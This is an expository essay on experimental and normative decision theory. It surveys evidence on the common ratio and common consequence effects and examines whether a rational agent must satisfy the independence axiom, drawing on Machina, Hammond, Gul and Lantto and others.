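Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes random errors, and prefers a sure sum to a gamble by some margin in utility. Dividing the chances of winning in both options by four also divides that margin by four. If the errors stay the same size, they outweigh the preference more often. This person might choose the sure sum 80% of the time and its scaled-down version only 60% of the time, with no change in preference. If the person preferred the gamble, the same errors would have the opposite effect.

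McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, measured preferences using amounts of money instead of choices. Participants stated what sure sum was as good as, say, an 80% chance of a prize, and what sum, won with a 25% chance, was as good as a 20% chance of the same prize. An expected utility maximiser would give the same sum both times, and errors centred on the truth would average out. The study found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference among 900 online participants. The same participants also made choices, which showed how noise could create the common ratio effect.

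Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, accept that noise could explain the older choice data. To address this, they had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and recorded how long each decision took. People decide faster when one option is clearly better, so decision times help reveal preferences. Suppose that, for every time limit t, a person picks x within t at least as often as y. Then any combination of utility function and error distribution that fits the data, within a very broad class, must rank x at least as high as y.

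This condition revealed a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, 52% to 65% of the students with revealed preferences favoured the riskier option when the chances were scaled down, compared with 9% to 14% when the safer option was certain. The common consequence effect appeared in two of three problems. In the third, 31% favoured the riskier option in one version and 33% in the other. Because the method detects these reversals within individuals, it provides the most convincing evidence against the claim that the effects are only noise. However, the probabilities were close to the classic ones, so the result shows that the preferences exist but gives little evidence of how far they extend.

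In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) criticised the use of valuations to test for the paradox. For example, a person whose utility is the square root of money might value a gamble at 5 units of utility, or $25. If errors are equally likely to raise or lower the 5 by 1, the person states $36 or $16, which average $26. If the errors are 4 units, the stated values are $81 and $1, which average $41. Average valuations therefore depend on the amount of noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved that a risk-averse expected utility maximiser with suitable noise could produce any pair of positive averages. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the errors in the two tasks are correlated.

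The objection weakens the 2024 result but doesn't reverse it. Errors of the same size in utility would matter more in the scaled-down task and would bias average valuations towards a common ratio effect, so this bias can't explain why McGranaghan's team found none.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test based on choices. It counts a common ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. Under many models of noise, an expected utility maximiser still picks the preferred option more than half the time, so the majority should not switch. They applied the test to 143 experiments that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann collected in 2023. About 41% showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed its reverse. In the 2024 experiment's choice data, both figures were 10%.

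This test has a weakness when people in a group have different preferences. Suppose two-thirds prefer the safer option in both problems and one-third prefer the riskier one. If the first group makes no errors in the first problem but chooses at random in the second, the share choosing the safer option falls from two-thirds to one-third, even though nobody's preference has changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test allowing for every such possibility can hardly ever reject expected utility. In 10,000 simulated experiments with agents who followed prospect theory, such a test detected the violation 3 times, while their own test detected it 9,727 times.

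### Away from the classic probabilities

Both sides of this dispute agree that the results depend on which probabilities the experimenter picks. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 143 common ratio experiments together with 81 common consequence experiments from a 2022 survey by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko. They subtracted the share of people showing the reverse pattern from the share showing the classic one. For the common ratio effect, the difference was 30 percentage points at Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 19 points at others. For the common consequence effect, it was 17 points at Allais's probabilities and −3 points at others.

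They then ran their own experiment with 2,102 online participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. Each combination links three questions, and in each one the participant states the prize H that would make the two options equally good. The table shows one combination, with rounded average answers.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Average H |
|---|---|---|
| $15 for certain | 50% chance of H | $38 |
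| $15 for certain | 80% chance of $15, 10% chance of H | $29 |
| 20% chance of $15 | 10% chance of H | $33 |

Expected utility predicts the same answer to all three questions. People ask for a smaller prize in the third question than in the first, which is the common ratio effect, but a larger prize in the third than in the second, which is the *reverse* of the common consequence effect. The riskier option in the second question is a mixture of the two options in the first, so the low answer of $29 means that people like mixtures.

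Near the classic probabilities, the common ratio and common consequence effects both appeared, and participants liked mixtures only weakly. But the common ratio effect faded when the chances were scaled down only a little, and the common consequence effect reversed when the gamble had a low chance of winning. Binary choices by the same participants gave the same average results. Individuals varied a great deal. The combination in the table was the most common, but it accounted for only 15% of responses.

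The reversed effect reflects a more complicated pattern than plain fanning in, because the slope changes along a single indifference curve. When H is $31, someone with the average valuations prefers the sure $15 to the 50% chance of $31, but prefers the mixture of the two to the sure $15. The indifference curve through the bottom-left corner therefore starts out shallow and becomes steep further up. Its first stretch is flatter than the curve near the bottom-right corner, which is the opposite of what Hypothesis II requires. Over its whole length it can still be steeper on average, which is why the common ratio effect survives. The reversal therefore counts against the hypothesis even if average slopes fan out.

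Rival models do no better than Machina's hypothesis. Weighted utility, implicit expected utility and disappointment aversion have straight indifference curves, so they imply that someone indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent to any mixture of them. The standard versions of prospect theory predict both classic effects everywhere. Machina's quadratic example implies a dislike of mixtures, because squaring an average makes V convex in the probabilities.

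McGranaghan and colleagues propose a different quadratic form, which they call upside potential. People first decide which outcomes count as winning, and then value a lottery at

V = E[u] + P·E[φ],

where P is the total probability of winning something and φ is the value of each winning outcome, with φ = 0 for the rest. A chance p of H is worth p·u(H) + p²·φ(H). The squared probability makes people cautious about gambles that may pay nothing. Scaling all chances down by a factor r shrinks the first term by r and the second by r², so the caution fades and the common ratio effect follows. A mixture appeals because it offers a better chance of winning than the gamble and better winnings than the sure sum.

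The reversal occurs, for example, when u equals money and φ is 36 for $15 and 114 for $31. The sure $15 is then worth 51.0, the 50% chance of $31 is worth 44.0 and the mixture is worth 51.3. The 20% chance of $15 is worth 4.44 and the 10% chance of $31 is worth 4.24. These values imply the same choices as the average valuations do when H is $31.

The model permits 7 of the 13 possible transitive combinations of the three effects, which cover 81% of preferences once McGranaghan and colleagues correct for noise. However, they built it after seeing the data, and it doesn't specify which outcomes count as winning when none of them is zero. The model is smooth, so Machina's local utility analysis applies to it in full. No one has yet tested its prediction that the curves fan out in the upper left of the triangle, where people are certain to win something.

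## Must a rational agent satisfy the independence axiom?

That people violate independence is a descriptive finding, and it does not settle the normative question of whether a rational agent must satisfy the axiom. Many people also make mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody revises arithmetic because of them. Allais and his opponents were arguing mainly about the normative question.

In 1952, Allais put a version of his problem to Leonard Savage, who gave the common answers and so violated his own theory. Savage later rewrote the lotteries as prizes on 100 numbered tickets and decided to ignore the 89 tickets that pay the same under both options. He then changed his second answer, and wrote in 1954 that in doing so "I have corrected an error".

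### What people do when they reconsider

If violations of independence are mistakes, people should correct them once someone explains the axiom. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments against the choices they had made in an Allais problem with hypothetical prizes. Afterwards, the most common response still violated independence.

An online experiment at the University of Osnabrück, published in 2024, repeated the test with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 of them violated independence. These 60 read an argument for complying, and 32 then complied. The other 87 read Allais's case for violating independence, and 31 switched to Allais's pattern. The overall violation rate was about 41% both before and after the arguments. Violations were split about equally between Allais's pattern and its reverse beforehand, but afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and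 11 showed the reverse. This shift is partly a result of the design, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern.

The evidence in Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), *When Choices Are Mistakes*, is more favourable to Savage. They asked 110 participants whether they would let various rules choose for them, and explained each rule with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. Of the participants, 83% accepted independence and 14% accepted its exact opposite, which was included to catch people who would accept any rule. Three-quarters of those who accepted independence then violated it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the 96 resulting conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 34% of cases, gave up the axiom in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%.

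A larger online version with 500 people makes these revisions harder to interpret. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but those who had picked the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule just as often. Some people apparently just want their choices to match whatever rule they have picked. Participants with above-average scores on a reasoning test were also about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices.

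Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better. They left out the absurd rules, let people revise every decision, and displayed the lotteries so that people could compare what each would pay on the same draw. They tested branch independence instead of the full axiom. Under branch independence, changing a payoff that both options share should not change the choice. Only 40% of their 237 participants wanted this rule to determine their choices.

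Herweg and colleagues studied violations of branch independence and three other axioms. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person violated the axiom, declined to endorse it and violated it again. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone. However, someone who never endorsed an axiom and never changed an answer would count as violating it intentionally, so some of the 70% may reflect a lack of interest.

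Many people stand by their violations of independence on reflection, so the violations are hard to dismiss as slips. But people can be wrong on reflection too. Savage's side needs an argument that violating independence defeats the violator's own purposes.

### Can a trader exploit someone who violates independence?

In the early 1980s, Machina argued that people who violate the axiom won't necessarily "make book against themselves", which is the usual charge against them. The charge is that they will accept a series of trades that each look good to them but leave them with something plainly worse than what they started with. Each trade a person accepts must raise V, and V respects dominance if the local utility functions are all increasing, so the trades can't end in a lottery that the starting lottery dominates.

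This is correct as long as the person makes every trade before any of the uncertainty resolves. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts a case Howard Raiffa described in 1968, in which some of it resolves first. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Someone who draws an orange ball gets a fixed prize, here set at nothing. Someone who draws a white ball chooses between $1 million and the gamble L, which has ten chances in eleven of paying $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take L amounts to choosing a3 in Allais's second problem, and planning to take the $1 million amounts to choosing a4.

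The person with the quadratic V from the earlier example prefers a3 to a4 (0.142 against 0.134), so they plan to take L. Suppose they then draw a white ball and value the remaining options afresh. V is 3.000 for the $1 million and 2.913 for L, so they drop the plan and take the $1 million.

A trader can profit from this change of mind. Suppose the person holds a ticket that pays $1 million if they draw white from Raiffa's urn. The trader offers to swap it for a ticket that pays L if they draw white from a second urn, in which 105 of the 1,000 balls are white. V is 0.1346 for the new ticket and 0.1342 for the old one, so they accept. If they draw a white ball, the trader offers a 99% chance of $1 million in exchange for L. V is 2.950 for the offer and 2.913 for L, so they accept again. The two swaps reduce their overall chance of winning $1 million from 11% to about 10.4%.

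Someone who foresees their own change of mind will refuse the first swap. Economists call this sophisticated choice, as opposed to the myopic choice of the person who accepts the trades. But foresight has a drawback too. A sophisticated person might have to choose between Raiffa's urn, with the decision still to come after a white ball, and the second urn's ticket, which pays L with no decision to make. They know that with Raiffa's urn they would take the $1 million, so they value it at 0.1342 and choose the second urn, which they value at 0.1346. To avoid their own later choice, they accept a 10.5% chance of L when they could have had an 11% chance by choosing Raiffa's urn and then L.

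The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends independence with an argument from this kind of loss in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. He objects that the person follows one plan when another available plan dominates it. His argument is harder to dismiss than the trader's trick because it doesn't depend on anyone being short-sighted.

### The premises of the dynamic argument

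The urn is one example, and the economist Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that the problem is general. Hammond's result appears in compact form in Gul and Lantto (1990), *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. The argument needs three premises about how an agent behaves when chance events and choices alternate:

- Dynamic consistency: at each later choice, the agent carries out the plan that it judged best at the start.
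- Consequentialism: at each choice, the agent looks only at what can still happen and ignores branches that did not occur.
- Reduction: the agent judges a plan only by the final probabilities it gives to the outcomes.

Suppose an agent would choose lottery P over lottery Q if offered both. Now suppose a chance event comes first, so that the agent gets to choose between P and Q with probability α and otherwise receives R. If it reaches the choice, the outcomes still possible are the same as in the simple offer, so by consequentialism it takes P. By dynamic consistency, taking P must also have been the best plan at the start. By reduction, that plan is the mixture of P and R, and the plan of taking Q is the mixture of Q and R. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with P for any R and α, which is what independence requires.

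If the agent's preferences are also continuous and favour dominating lotteries, the agent must maximise expected utility. Anyone who defends Allais's choices must therefore give up one of the premises. Few people want to give up dynamic consistency, because of the losses just described.

### Risk already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism. The independence axiom lets an agent evaluate each branch of a lottery separately from the others, but someone who makes Allais's choices does not. Consequentialism requires the same separate evaluation when choices are spread over time, so it assumes what people who reject the axiom deny. Machina holds that a risk that came to nothing is over but can still matter to the person who ran it.

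On this account, the person who draws a white ball from Raiffa's urn should still compare the whole lotteries, including the 89% chance of nothing that they have just escaped. L still has the higher V, so they take it as planned. The trader cannot exploit them either. After a white ball from the second urn, they compare a 10.5% chance of L (V = 0.135) with a 10.4% chance of $1 million (V = 0.126) and keep L. They also would not pay to avoid a later choice, because they trust themselves to make it as planned. Machina's earlier argument against exploitation now applies to decisions made after part of the uncertainty has resolved.

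Machina's best-known illustration is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child points out that, by her own preferences, she should now toss again. If she ignored tosses that had already happened, she would have to agree, and would go on tossing. Instead, she sensibly gives the treat to the winner. Gul and Lantto reasonably reply that the example depends on fairness between the children, which has little to do with one person's attitude to risk. The example shows that a past risk can matter, but leaves open whether it should matter to someone choosing only for themselves.

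Machina's position also has the awkward consequence that two people with the same V and identical prospects can choose differently. Someone simply offered $1 million or L takes the $1 million, while someone who has just drawn a white ball takes L. The theory also needs a rule for how far back to look. If the 89% chance of nothing counts, a risk the person ran last year might count too, and V alone doesn't determine where to begin.

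Edward McClennen arrived at much the same behaviour in a different way, which he called resolute choice. Lotito explains it with an example from Hammond that involves no risk. Someone considering an addictive drug would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have started, though, they will prefer to continue. A myopic person starts and becomes an addict, and a sophisticated person never starts. A resolute person starts and later stops because that was the plan, even though by then they would rather continue.

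Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's agents as substantially equivalent, since both carry out the plan they originally judged best. But Machina's agent still prefers L after the white ball and needs no willpower to take it, while McClennen's resolute agent has to act against a present preference. The drug example makes it seem optimistic to expect people to do that, although sticking to a plan about an urn is presumably easier than giving up a drug.

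### Giving up reduction

Uzi Segal's 1990 theory drops the premise that only final probabilities matter. The agent evaluates a two-stage lottery by replacing each second-stage lottery with the sure sum they consider equally good. In Raiffa's urn, L is worth less than $1 million to the person in the example, so they plan to take the $1 million and later do so. They are dynamically consistent and consequentialist, but they can still show Allais's pattern by choosing a3 over a4 when each lottery resolves in a single draw.

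The drawback is that the person cares how a lottery is divided into stages. They would choose a single draw with a 9.55% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of L, even though the latter gives a 10% chance of $5 million overall. People can have reasons to care about timing, since an early result can help them plan and waiting can be unpleasant. But if both stages happen within the same minute, it is hard to see why anyone should accept a lower chance of the same prize. The theory is more attractive as a description of people who find two-stage lotteries confusing.

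### A weaker form of consequentialism

Gul and Lantto accept Machina's point about consequentialism and ask how much of the principle still holds. Past risk might affect a later choice through disappointment or elation, so they consider cases where neither can arise.

Gul and Lantto's weak consequentialism applies when someone is following one of their best plans and chance brings them to a further choice. If one of the lotteries they judged best at the start is still on offer, and everything else on offer was also obtainable at the start, that lottery must still be one of the best choices.

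Weak consequentialism strongly restricts how an agent can rank mixtures of lotteries. Suppose someone who is indifferent between lotteries P and Q can either take P outright or enter a gamble that sometimes gives them Q and sometimes lets them choose between P and Q. If they enter and always pick Q, they get Q for certain, which is as good as P. By weak consequentialism, entering and picking P must be just as good. That plan is a mixture of P and Q, so the mixture must be as good as P. Gul and Lantto proved that, for dynamically consistent agents whose preferences are continuous and respect dominance, weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness.

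A condition about simplifying decisions is also equivalent to betweenness. Suppose two of someone's plans for getting to work are tied for best: driving if it rains and cycling if it's sunny, or taking the bus if it rains and walking if it's sunny. The condition requires that driving in the rain and walking in the sun be just as good, which seems natural.

This result counts against the quadratic V in the example, which implies a dislike of mixtures. But it doesn't show that a rational agent must satisfy independence. In Raiffa's urn, neither $1 million for certain nor L for certain was obtainable before the draw, so weak consequentialism doesn't apply. Someone with straight indifference lines that fan out can therefore take L without violating it. Gul and Lantto conclude that a normative theory should be limited to betweenness preferences, which still allow Allais's choices.

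*Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) offers another compromise. It examines when a person can keep both dynamic consistency and full consequentialism while using the same kind of non-expected-utility model throughout. For rank-dependent and betweenness models, this is possible only if the person departs from expected utility in at most one stage of the decision. The result avoids Hammond's argument only in limited cases, since his premises have to hold for every way of arranging the stages.

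### Maximising V without a single utility function

If Machina is right, a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, but it must still have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and prefer dominating ones. Its goals are as definite as those of an expected utility maximiser, and when it faces a series of decisions, it can list the available plans, work out the final lottery each one leads to, and carry out the plan with the highest V.

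Planning can be much harder for an agent who violates independence. Suppose a decision has 20 possible branches, with two options on each. An expected utility maximiser can settle each branch separately, which takes 20 comparisons. An agent whose choice on one branch depends on the others may have to compare more than a million complete plans.

Betweenness removes most of this burden. Gul and Lantto showed that, within any one decision problem, an agent with such preferences behaves as if it were maximising a single expected utility function, the one that belongs to the indifference line of its best plan. The agent doesn't know that line in advance but can find it by repeated halving. It takes the sum midway between the best and worst prizes and uses the utility function for that sum to check whether any lottery is at least as good as that sum. If any are, it keeps those lotteries and searches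 the upper half of the range; otherwise it searches the lower half. With prizes between nothing and $5 million, ten rounds leave only lotteries whose sure equivalents are within about $5,000 of the best.

The utility function may differ between decision problems, as the local utilities of the person in the quadratic example also show. If an orange ball pays nothing, the local utilities at a4 give L an expected value of 1.51 and the $1 million a value of 1.44, so the person takes L after a white ball. If an orange ball pays $1 million, the local utilities at a1 give L an expected value of 4.91 and the $1 million a value of 5, so the person takes the $1 million. Someone who watched only the choices after a white ball would see the person choose differently between the same two options, and could not explain both choices with one utility function.
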